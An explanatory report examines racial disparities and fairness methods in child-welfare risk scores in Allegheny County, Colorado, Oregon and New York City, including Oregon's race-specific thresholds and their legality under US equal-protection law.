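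Most of the change came from referrals scoring 18 to 20. Before the tool, screeners turned away a larger share of white referrals than Black referrals in this range. The tool's high-risk protocol covers most of these referrals, and the gap among them fell by 6 percentage points, or 65%. Racial gaps also became more similar across screeners. Among the 29 who had handled at least 20 referrals in each period, fewer had very large gaps afterwards.

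Crediting the tool with all these changes assumes that screening rates for Black and white referrals would have moved in parallel without it. Another effort to reduce racial gaps at around the same time would break that assumption. So might the opioid crisis, which mainly affected white communities, although the researchers adjusted for referrals that mentioned drugs or alcohol. They found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, but the quarterly figures are noisy. The yearly figures are more troubling, because the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again. The drop lasted only in the top score band, where a rule supported it, so the effect probably owes more to the rule than to the information in the score.

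For removals, the outcome was whether any child on the referral entered foster care within three months. The racial gap was 3.7 points before the tool and fell by 1.9 points in a simple before-and-after comparison. For this outcome, the researchers could also use a control group, the abuse referrals that the county must investigate whatever the score. If another reform had been narrowing racial gaps throughout the agency, the gap among abuse referrals should have narrowed too.

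The racial gap in abuse referrals hardly changed. Subtracting that small change from the change in the neglect gap leaves a fall of 1.7 points, or 48% of an earlier gap of about 3.5 points. This comparison assumes only that the two gaps would have moved together without the tool, which is easier to believe. But the data lacked abuse referrals from before 2015, which left a smaller sample, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to essentially no change.

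A narrower gap could still have left children worse off, so the researchers also counted mistakes. Each figure below is a share of all neglect referrals in that group.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a removal within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Screened in, but no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
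| Screened in, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Missed removals fell by 22% among white referrals and 11% among Black referrals, and investigations in which nothing was substantiated fell by 18% in both groups. Apparently needless investigations became more common among abuse referrals over the same period, so a general change in how the agency worked probably doesn't explain these declines. In the top score band, however, more investigations ended without a removal than before, which is expected under a rule that sends most of those families to an investigator.

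The racial gaps in mistakes did not narrow much. The difference between Black and white referrals in missed removals was 1.5 points both before and after the tool. For investigations without a removal, the difference fell from 5.8 points to 5.6, and for unsubstantiated investigations it fell from 3.1 to 2.4. The county moved closer to statistical parity and made fewer recorded mistakes in both groups, but a larger share of Black referrals still ended in each kind of mistake. These are shares of all referrals, not the error rates that equalized odds compares, so we can't tell from the table whether the county moved closer to that standard.

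Rittenhouse and colleagues also applied Baron's approach, but they could calculate only a range for unwarranted disparity in screening because referrals in Allegheny County do not seem to reach screeners at random. With removal within six months as M, the disparity was roughly 9 to 10 points before the tool and 6 to 7 points after it.

The earlier range is close to the raw gap of 10.9 points, but this does not show that almost none of that gap was justified. Removal is uncommon, so the great majority of children in both groups have M = 0, and matching children on M leaves most of the raw gap in place even if the groups differ in less extreme forms of risk. The measure also assumes that courts remove only real victims of maltreatment. The researchers concede that courts make mistakes but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they do.

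### The score without the workers

An earlier study of the same tool, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict these results. It found that the tool on its own would have produced a much larger racial gap than the workers who used it did. The study used scores from the tool's first version to calculate what would have happened if the county had investigated every child scoring 15 or more and no others. The county has never operated this way, but some critics worry that an agency short of money might.

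The county supplied updated data in April 2022, after the team had written its paper, and the team repeated its calculations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives both sets of results. The figures are the percentage-point gaps between the shares of Black and white children screened in.

| | Original data | Updated data |
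|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 20.0 | 17.9 |

Cheng and colleagues mainly compared the racial gap in decisions by workers who had the tool with the gap the score alone would produce. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared it with the gap in workers' decisions before the tool was introduced. Both can be right, because the gap for workers with the tool can be smaller than either of the others.

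A score with a large racial gap could still shrink the gap in workers' decisions. In a hypothetical group of 100 Black and 100 white referrals, 50 of the Black referrals and 30 of the white ones score high. If screeners investigated only the high-scoring referrals, the gap would be 20 points. If they instead worked without the score, they might investigate 33 of the 50 high-scoring Black referrals, 15 of the 30 high-scoring white ones, and 40% of the low-scoring referrals in each group. They would then investigate 53 Black referrals and 43 white ones, a gap of 10 points.

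Now suppose a default rule brings the rate for high-scoring referrals to 70% in both groups, and nothing else changes. The totals become 55 and 49, and the gap falls to 6 points because screeners now treat high-scoring white families like high-scoring Black ones. The remaining 6 points come from the score, because more of the Black families score high.

The comparison with past practice is the relevant one for a county deciding whether to give its screeners a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues fairly object that the score-alone policy is purely theoretical, but it is a useful warning to any county tempted to cut staff and rely on the score alone.

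The size of the gap depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool's display changes from medium to high risk there, and because it would lead to roughly as many investigations as workers ordered. That cut-off also produces the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20, but the gap was larger for the score alone than for the workers at every cut-off in that range. The team's interviews and observations with 13 screeners and supervisors suggest that the workers' gap was smaller because they considered the whole referral and made allowances for what the score could not take into account.

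The accuracy comparison was less robust. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%. In the updated data, the score was right for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues sensibly concluded that they could no longer tell which was more accurate.

The updated data also cast some doubt on the 3.3-point fall in the screening gap. In those data, the gap fell by only 0.7 points between the periods before and after the tool. One team counted children and the other counted referrals, and the period before the tool begins in 2015 in one study and 2010 in the other. The size of the fall depends a good deal on such choices.

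### A randomised trial in Colorado

In a before-and-after comparison, something other than the tool may have changed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided this problem with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six workers there meet on weekday mornings to decide which referrals to investigate. The trial randomly assigned each household, when it first appeared, to have its score shown to the team or hidden. The household kept that assignment if somebody reported it again.

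The score was similar to Allegheny County's and also left out race, but it had no default rule, and teams could ignore it. They mentioned a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

The trial's main strength is that it measured harm using hospital records from across the state. A record of a broken arm does not depend on what a caseworker or judge thinks of the family, but it only exists if someone takes the child to hospital. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries and drug exposure, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046).

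In their abstract, Grimon and Mills report that child injuries fell by 29%. Their results table shows a fall of 21% for the whole sample, from about 0.17 injury admissions per child to 0.13, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The larger figure appears to come from children referred in the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer but had not planned to analyse separately. The score probably reduced harm, but it is uncertain by how much.

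Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, because the children they screened out later came to less harm than those screened out by teams without the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The meeting notes offer some support for this, since teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new.

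The results on race are much less certain, because only 170 of the children (3.6%) were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the scores investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children. When teams could see the scores, the two rates were similar. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so chance may explain part of the change. Across all Black children, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

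The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a software command.

In the Colorado county, the racial gap narrowed among low-scoring children, while in Allegheny County it narrowed mostly among high-scoring referrals. This is likely because Allegheny County had a default rule for high scores and the Colorado county did not.

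Two other studies give no sign that scores generally widen racial gaps. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

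Eiermann (2024) analysed more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted risk scores, agencies confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among high-risk and poorer children. The scores did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment, and their effects varied by county.

### What workers do with the number

Most of these studies relied on written records of what workers decided. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to analyse what workers said when they saw a score. The meetings covered 207 referrals, a random subset of which went to teams that could see a score. Those teams were supposed to discuss each referral first, then look at the score and take it into account.

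Workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. When such a score matched their view, they said so and moved on. Middling scores frustrated them. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought middling scores were useless.

This is partly a misunderstanding of the scale, because the score is a rank. In Douglas County, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and even those scoring 20 had only a 35% chance. A 12 meant removal was unlikely, not an even chance. The screen also showed the percentages, but the workers discussed only the score.

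When an extreme score contradicted their view, workers usually explained it away. They said the score gave too much weight to old events or missed details in the new report. They also guessed that it was especially sensitive to alcohol abuse, sexual abuse and allegations involving young children. Some of these objections were sound, since the score did not use the current allegation. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

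A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing a referral about the same child. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions across the transcripts.

The transcripts come from one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. But if workers elsewhere respond similarly, a score without a default rule will change few decisions in the middle of the scale, whatever its effect on racial gaps at the ends. That would fit the results from Allegheny County, where the lasting change was in the band that the high-risk protocol covers. It fits the trial by Grimon and Mills less well, because the score there appears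 to have improved decisions even though teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children.

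## Oregon: using race to correct a score

Allegheny County left race out of its score and checked for racial gaps afterwards. The Oregon Department of Human Services (Oregon DHS) instead measured how often its scores were wrong for each racial group, then gave each group its own thresholds to bring the error rates closer together. Two of its analysts, Purdy and Glass, explain the method in detail in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). They call unawareness, or leaving race out of a score, a "misguided" idea of fairness because it leaves proxies for race in place.

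### A score for sending children home

The Oregon score concerns whether staff should return a child in foster care or another placement to the parents, a decision made much later than hotline screening. It predicts failed reunification, meaning that the child returns to care for at least 14 days within a year of going home. About 17% of reunifications fail.

False positives and false negatives therefore mean something different here. A false positive is a child who gets a high score but would have stayed at home if returned, and the score could keep that child in care longer. A false negative is a child who gets a low score, goes home and ends up back in care. Purdy and Glass also wanted families with high scores to get extra support, so a high score might help a family or count against it.

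The model was built from records covering August 2011 to January 2020. It combines many small decision trees and uses more than 500 inputs, including the child's age and racial group. Its AUC was 0.73. Three thresholds convert the predicted chance that a reunification will fail into a score from 1 to 4. The middle threshold, 12.75%, is the average prediction. With the correction, 7% of reunifications scoring 1 failed, compared with 51% of those scoring 4.

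Staff decisions seemed to have little to do with this risk. Among children who had been in care for 90 days, 40% of those scoring 1 went home within the next year, compared with 32% of those scoring 4. Purdy and Glass see this as an opportunity for the tool. They may be right, but the model was trained only on data from children whom staff had chosen to send home. The low-scoring children who stayed in care may have faced dangers that were not in the records.

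### Choosing the groups and the criterion

The correction uses four groups. White children made up about 66% of reunifications, Black children 5%, and Native American children 10%. The Native American group also includes any child covered by the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law that protects the ties between children and their tribes. The remaining 19% were Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian. These children share a group because Purdy and Glass merged each population that was too small to analyse separately with the group whose failure rate was most similar. An Asian child's threshold therefore depends partly on outcomes for Hispanic children.

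Purdy and Glass also checked for unfairness by sex and found none. They did not consider age as a protected attribute, although the model uses it.

A work group that included caseworkers, former foster children, foster parents and a tribal representative helped choose the fairness criterion. It settled on equalized odds, which Purdy and Glass call "error rate balance". They rejected statistical parity because it ignores outcomes, and also rejected rules that equalize only one type of error. Such a rule may suit loans, where every applicant wants to be approved, but some children are better off at home and others in care.

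Calibration was harder to dismiss, and no realistic score can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ. Purdy and Glass argue that calibration exploits race to improve predictions, while equalized odds prevents race from serving as a proxy for the outcome. The contrast is odd because Oregon's method of equalizing errors requires using race, while calibrating a score does not.

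They had a better reason for rejecting individual fairness. Two families may have similar records only because people report one more readily, so a similarity measure could build in that bias. But the same worry applies to their own criterion, because a return to care is also an official decision.

### The correction step by step

Purdy and Glass first measure the imbalance. At each threshold, they calculate the false positive and false negative rates for all four groups. For each type of error, they compare every pair of groups by dividing the smaller rate by the larger, which gives 12 ratios in total. The lowest ratio is the balance score, and a score of 1 would mean that equalized odds holds exactly. Before the correction, the balance score was 0.68 at the low threshold, 0.61 at the middle one and 0.59 at the high one.

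A computer then searches for a set of group thresholds that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − w)(1 − balance) + w × (share of scores that change).

The weight w sets how much closeness to the original scores counts in the search. If w is 1, no scores change, and if w is 0, only balance counts. Purdy and Glass tried 101 values of w, each on 200 random samples containing one reunification per child, and averaged the resulting thresholds. Even the best balance required changing fewer than 5% of scores, so they chose the values of w that gave the most balance.

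The results at the middle threshold, which separates scores of 1 and 2 from scores of 3 and 4, were as follows.

| | Black | Native American | Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reunifications that fail | 20.7% | 19.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Threshold before | 12.75% | 12.75% | 12.75% | 12.75% |
| Threshold after | 14.6% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| False positive rate before | 34.0% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 27.9% |
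| False positive rate after | 29.4% | 28.7% | 25.2% | 28.7% |
| False negative rate before | 35.2% | 32.5% | 38.1% | 39.0% |
| False negative rate after | 38.3% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 38.1% |

Before the correction, a child with a 13% predicted chance of failure got a score of 3, whatever their race. After it, a white or Hispanic child with the same predicted chance still got a 3, but a Black or Native American child got a 2.

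The correction changed 4.76% of the risk scores and raised the balance scores to 0.83, 0.82 and 0.87. Accuracy fell from 46% to 45% at the low threshold and from 71% to 70% at the middle one. At the high threshold it stayed at 83%, the same accuracy as predicting that every reunification will succeed.

The correction changes results more within groups than overall. Based on the rates in the table, out of every 1,000 Black children sent home, about 36 fewer get a needless high score with the correction, but the tool misses about six more who will return to care. Out of every 1,000 children in the Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian group, about 40 more get a needless high score, and the tool identifies about eight more who will return.

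The same rates imply that about 33% of high scores were right in each group before the correction, compared with about 35% for Black children and 31% for the other group afterwards. Purdy and Glass report that calibration got worse. They accept that staff may then adjust for race on their own, and propose training to address this.

The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Purdy and Glass tested the thresholds on the same records they used to set them. They reply that these records cover every reunification rather than a sample. The gains could still be overstated, because the tool is for future children and only about one in 20 of the past cases involved a Black child.

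### Two thresholds in a small example

Suppose 100 children from group A and 100 from group B go home, and the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Among children with a predicted risk of 40%, for example, exactly 40% of those in each group return to care.

| Predicted risk | Children in A | Return to care in A | Children in B | Return to care in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 40 | 4 |
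| 40% | 10 | 4 | 30 | 12 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 30 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

With a threshold of 40% for both groups, the tool flags 20 children in A and 60 in B. It wrongly flags 8 of the 80 children in A who would stay home (10%), and 24 of the 60 such children in B (40%). It misses 8 of the 20 children in A who return to care (40%), and 4 of the 40 such children in B (10%).

If B's threshold rises to 80% and A's stays at 40%, the tool flags 30 children in B, of whom 6 would have stayed home, and misses 16 who return to care. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40%, so equalized odds holds exactly. The change spares 18 families in B a needless flag, but the tool misses 12 more children who return to care. The share of flags that are correct, which was 60% in both groups under the single threshold, stays at 60% in A and rises to 80% in B.

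The predictions in this example are unbiased. The error rates differed at first only because a larger share of group B was at high risk. A gap in error rates alone therefore does not show that anyone has treated a group unfairly, which is important for the law.

### The hotline tool, 2018 to 2022

Oregon had already used this kind of correction at its child-abuse hotline. Eleven screeners began using the Safety at Screening Tool in December 2018, and about 90% of the state's screeners were using it by July 2019, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. The agency modelled the tool on Allegheny County's first version, with one score for removal and another for a later investigation. Unlike Allegheny County, Oregon drew only on child-welfare records and showed screeners the scores of every child on the report. The tool used both race and age as inputs.

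In a November 2019 report, Oregon DHS gave the error rates for the removal score, counting a score of 3 or 4 as high risk. The report's group codes appear to stand for Black, Hispanic, Native American, and white or Asian children.

| | False positive rate, before | After | False negative rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
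| Native American | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| White or Asian | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The balance score rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. The false positive rate fell by seven points for Native American children, who had been treated most unequally, but rose for every other group. It rose by six points for Black families, though a racial correction might be expected to reduce needless flags for them.

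Oregon DHS tested the tool on 144,166 children, of whom 7% were later removed from home. At the overall rates in the table, the correction would have given high scores to about 5,400 more children who were not removed and about 400 more who were. Equalized odds did not require this increase in false positives, since the state could also have balanced the error rates across racial groups with fewer of them. The agency said in its research brief that the correction improved predictions for each racial group, but its figures don't support that, because in every group one type of error became more common.

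These results come from old records, and the agency's two documents give no figures for how racial gaps changed once screeners had the tool. Oregon DHS acknowledged that any effect would be hard to isolate. It was merging its local hotlines into one at the time, and it hired about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. Families could not judge how the tool affected them either, because Oregon did not share its scores, according to the Associated Press.

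Oregon stopped using the tool at the end of June 2022. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the agency told staff it had decided, after "extensive analysis", to drop the tool to reduce disparities in which families it investigates. A spokesman added that the tool could not work with the state's new screening process, but would not say what disparities the agency had found. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press had reported on racial gaps in Allegheny County's scores, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had been asking the agency about bias. The state gave racial equity as its reason, but offered no evidence that the correction had failed and mentioned no legal problem. Some months earlier, the state had paused its trial of the reunification score, citing "inadequate data".

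The replacement, Structured Decision Making, is a standard assessment that helps screeners decide whether a report needs a visit and how soon. Oregon DHS said this decision should be as transparent and equitable as possible. The agency was still using the system in February 2024, when it issued a manual, *SDM Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024).

### What US law settles

Oregon's correction gives children with the same predicted risk different scores because of their race, which lawyers call "disparate treatment". They use "disparate impact" for a rule that does not mention race but affects one racial group more than another, as using jail history in a score may.

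The Fourteenth Amendment requires state agencies to give everyone equal protection of the laws. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This standard applies even when the government has good intentions. The Supreme Court applies a much weaker standard to classifications by age. It held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a disparate impact alone does not violate the Constitution.

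Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including state child-welfare agencies. The Supreme Court reads it as banning the same racial classifications as the Constitution does. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Using a different threshold for each race still counts as intentional discrimination, even if well meant, because the agency deliberately treats people differently by race.

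In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority held that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure, that race worked against some applicants, and that the programmes had no clear end point. It also criticised the racial categories as imprecise. The majority said the Court's precedents had identified only two compelling interests outside higher education that could justify using race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons.

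For decades, federal regulations under Title VI went further than the statute by prohibiting disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to end this prohibition. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its disparate-impact rules, along with a clause that allowed, and sometimes required, funding recipients to use race to overcome such effects. The Department of Commerce (2026) made similar changes in April 2026.

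The Justice Department's repeal left other departments' regulations in place, as the National Law Review pointed out. These included the regulations of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the main federal funder of child welfare. HHS eliminated its own disparate-impact provisions in July 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately and without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). The HHS civil-rights director said the department would not pressure state agencies "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". HHS will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination.

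These repeals remove one defence of a racial correction, that an agency had to adjust its scores to comply with federal rules on disparate impact, but they do not themselves make the correction illegal. Whether those rules were ever valid is a separate dispute. The Justice Department now thinks they exceeded the statute, but in *Sandoval* the Court assumed they were valid without deciding.

Congress banned using different cut-offs by race on employment tests in 1991, and *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), a technical paper, treats separate thresholds for different groups as illegal in hiring and lending. Congress has passed no equally specific ban for child-welfare scores, so the legality of different cut-offs by race there depends on the general rules.

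### Whether the correction could be lawful

None of these Supreme Court cases concerned a risk score, so how they apply to Oregon is open to argument. The state's best defence would be that it was correcting its own discrimination. If a study like the one Baron and colleagues did in Michigan showed that Oregon's staff had removed Native American children more readily than white children in equal danger, a score fitted to those removals would reproduce the discrimination. If the state set a threshold to cancel that effect, and kept it only as long as the effect lasted, it could reasonably claim to be remedying a specific, identified wrong.

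This defence doesn't fit Oregon's actual correction well. Purdy and Glass designed the correction to reduce unequal error rates whatever their cause, and they did not estimate how much of the gap came from discrimination. As the small example shows, part or even all of such a gap can arise without discrimination.

Oregon's correction made calibration worse, so it can't be defended on the ground that using race makes the score more accurate. That is a serious argument for uses of race that improve calibration. If neighbours report Black families more readily, three past reports may indicate less danger in a Black family than in a white one, but a score that ignores race would give the reports the same weight. Some of the people whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed also wanted race used to correct bias.

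Protecting children is an important aim, but the Supreme Court has not let it excuse the use of race in the past. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a Florida court had taken a white girl from her mother, who was living with a Black man and later married him. The Supreme Court accepted that the child's interests mattered greatly but unanimously reversed the decision, because private prejudice could not justify the removal. Oregon's aim was far more sympathetic. But after the correction, its reunification score missed more failed reunifications among Black and Native American children, so it is hard to justify the correction on grounds of child safety.

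The details would also cause legal trouble. The state put Asian and Hispanic children in one group because their failure rates were similar, but in 2023 the Court criticized imprecise categories, among other things. That group also has the lowest threshold. A Hispanic child with a predicted risk of 12% gets a 3, while a white child with the same risk gets a 2, so a measure meant to promote equity can leave a minority family worse off than a white one. Purdy and Glass respond to the general objection to different standards by saying that rival methods also apply them, but less openly, and that equity is a core value of their department. The first point is fair, but a court would want a stronger justification than the department's values.

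Oregon could reply that the score only advises the staff who make the decision. This argument would help if the score had no influence on them, but then Oregon would have little reason to correct it. The state would have a better argument about some Native American children, because the Court has long treated membership of a federally recognised tribe as a political status rather than a racial one. But Oregon's group also included children on the basis of race alone, and in 2023 the Court declined to decide whether the Indian Child Welfare Act violates equal protection.

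A court would probably strike down a correction like Oregon's today. A narrower correction, tied to proven discrimination by the same agency, would have a better chance of surviving, but still not a good one. Using race as an ordinary input, as Allegheny County considered doing, would also face strict scrutiny.

An agency can still measure racial gaps, and it is legally safer to respond by changing the score's inputs while keeping one threshold for everyone. *Operationalizing Fairness* proposes a single threshold for this legal reason. But changing the inputs may achieve much less, since removing the most objectionable proxies from Allegheny County's model barely narrowed its racial gap.

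## New York City: neighbourhood as a proxy for race, and age as an input

New York City's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), leaves race out of its main risk score, as Allegheny County does. But it has used the family's neighbourhood as an input, which reintroduces some information about race. ACS uses the score to pick out families already under investigation whose cases should get a second look from senior staff, not to screen hotline calls.

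### Choosing open cases for review

Predictive analytics at first met resistance inside the agency. In 2016 a White House official asked Gladys Carrión, then the commissioner, about using it. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021) quotes her reply: "It scares the hell out of me." Carrión resigned later that year, after the killing of a boy whose family had had repeated contact with ACS. The agency launched the model in May 2018 under the next commissioner.

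On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of "severe harm", and the case gets the highest score among its children. A quality-assurance unit has time to review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and it takes those with the highest scores. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes this procedure. The annual figure is consistent with the 200 to 300 cases a month reported in The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (May 2025), which brought the model to wider notice. Reviewers look for steps the investigators have missed, and can tell them to interview more relatives, refer the family to services, or consult the agency's lawyers.

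"Severe harm" is a misleading name for the target outcome, which is that ACS substantiates an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. That could include a bruise but excludes severe neglect. Leaving neglect out has one clear merit, which is that neglect is the kind of maltreatment officials most easily confuse with poverty. Three quarters of ACS cases in 2023 alleged only neglect, according to Defector. But the same confusion can still enter through the inputs, which include how the family manages money and whether a parent can provide food and clothing.

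The outcome also depends on the agency's own staff, whereas in Allegheny County a judge has to order a removal. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer, told VICE that the tool could pressure staff to substantiate a case. ACS hides the scores from investigators and reviewers, but reviewers know how cases reach them, and an investigator who hears from the review unit can guess that the tool flagged the case.

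The Markup reports that the model used 279 variables and learned from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm. The city's account, in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), gives the training period as April 2014 to April 2016. The two sources may describe different versions of the model. Either way, ACS was still ranking families in 2024 by patterns eight to eleven years old.

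### Why deleting race does not delete the information

In an internal audit that The Markup obtained, ACS acknowledged that the model uses "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)". These include the family's borough, zoning area and community district, a smaller unit of local government.

Suppose ACS investigates 1,000 families in each of two districts. In North, 800 of the families are Black and 200 are white, and in South the numbers are reversed. In both districts, staff later substantiate abuse in 6% of the Black families and 2% of the white ones. A model that includes race will predict those rates. Without race, it can predict only each district's average, which is (48 + 4) / 1,000 = 5.2% in North and (12 + 16) / 1,000 = 2.8% in South.

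| Predicted risk | With race | District only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black family in North | 6% | 5.2% | 4% |
| White family in North | 2% | 5.2% | 4% |
| Black family in South | 6% | 2.8% | 4% |
| White family in South | 2% | 2.8% | 4% |
| Average, Black families | 6% | 4.7% | 4% |
| Average, white families | 2% | 3.3% | 4% |

Deleting race shrinks the gap between the average scores from 4 points to about 1.4, and the remaining gap comes from the district. If ACS reviewed the higher-scoring half of these cases, 80% of the reviewed families would be Black, although only half of the investigated families are. Each further proxy would restore more of the original gap. The number of past calls about a child is a likely proxy, since people report Black families in the city to ACS at seven times the rate of white families. The model uses both the number of calls and their length in minutes.

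After the deletion, the white family in North scores more than twice as high as before because of its neighbours, and the Black family in South scores less than half as high. Joyce McMillan, who runs a group for parents facing ACS, objects to this kind of inference: "My neighborhood alone makes me more likely to be abusive or neglectful?"

A district can also predict the outcome independently of race. If the rate were 6% for everyone in North and 2% for everyone in South, the average prediction would be 5.2% for Black families and 2.8% for white ones, and adding race to the model would not change its predictions. Deleting the district would then remove information about the recorded outcome, which might reflect danger or how closely ACS watches. Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union points out that ACS has offices in only some neighbourhoods, which skews its data.

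An auditor can tell the two cases apart only by comparing Black and white families within each district, so the agency must keep race in its test data even if it bars race from the score. Defector reports that the agency, in the ACS audit, "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups" and attributed it partly to genuine differences and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases". A useful next step would be to retrain the model without the geographic variables and publish the effect on its accuracy and the racial gap, as outside auditors did with other proxies in Allegheny County.

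### The mother's age and the child's age

The mother's age contributes to the score, and so do the number and ages of a child's siblings. ACS also used age before it had a model, when its criteria for choosing cases included whether the child was under one and whether a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. The agency tested the criteria and the model on past cases and concluded that the model was better at predicting which cases ended in harm.

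A model with 279 variables was unlikely to do worse than a short checklist. Anyone could understand the checklist, but it treated an 11-month-old and a 13-month-old differently whatever else was going on at home. The model can weigh age against its other variables.

The accuracy test, however, measures only how likely abuse is. The same blow does more damage to a baby than to a teenager, which is a good reason to put babies first. Suppose a baby has a 2% chance of abuse and a teenager has a 6% chance, and ACS considers abuse of a baby five times as bad as abuse of a teenager. The baby's case should then come first, since 2 × 5 is more than 6 × 1, but a model that predicts substantiated abuse will put the teenager first. ACS would have to decide how much worse an injury to a baby is, because data cannot determine that.

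A parent's age is harder to defend as an input than a child's. Extra attention to a baby is meant to benefit that baby, and every child spends a year under the age of one, so a rule that favours babies eventually treats all children alike. But a woman who has her first child at 32 is never a teenage mother, so if young mothers score higher, they bear a burden that she never will.

This is close to the objection to using race. ACS could reply that if the babies of young mothers really are in more danger, ignoring the mother's age means missing some of them. That is a serious argument, but it would equally justify using race wherever race improved the predictions, which ACS has ruled out. ACS therefore needs another reason to treat age and race differently. One might be that a mother's age often reflects her experience and the support she has, but then it would be fairer to measure the support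 directly, where the records allow it. Age may also be a proxy for race, if Black mothers under investigation are younger on average than white ones.

Siblings' ages are an in-between case. They help indicate how much strain a household is under, and the siblings may be in danger themselves, but a ten-year-old's case could move up the list because the child has a baby brother.

### Mostly wrong flags

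ACS acknowledged in its audit that the model's predictions about the cases it flags "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. Most flags would be wrong even if the model ranked cases well. Suppose 2% of the 50,000 investigations, or 1,000, end in severe harm. With 3,000 reviews, even a perfect ranking would produce 2,000 wrong flags. A more realistic model might find 250 of the 1,000, so 92% of its flags would be wrong, but choosing 3,000 cases at random would find only about 60.

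The share of wrong flags is a weak argument against the model unless a review harms the family. A wrong flag burdens a family less than one at the hotline stage would, because the family is already under investigation, but it can still mean more questions to teachers and relatives. ACS has not studied how the reviews affect cases, including whether they lead to more removals. A spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that it isn't feasible to design an experiment to test this. That is hard to accept, because Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a risk score in Colorado, and ACS could randomly choose which cases to review among those ranked just above and just below its cut-off, where the model's risk estimates are almost the same.

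### The agency's defence and the critics' case

Kaufman concedes that no predictive tool is entirely free of bias, and stresses that staff, never the model, decide what happens to a family. She says ACS audits the model to check whether it performs similarly for all racial and ethnic groups and gives similar predictions for children with similar histories.

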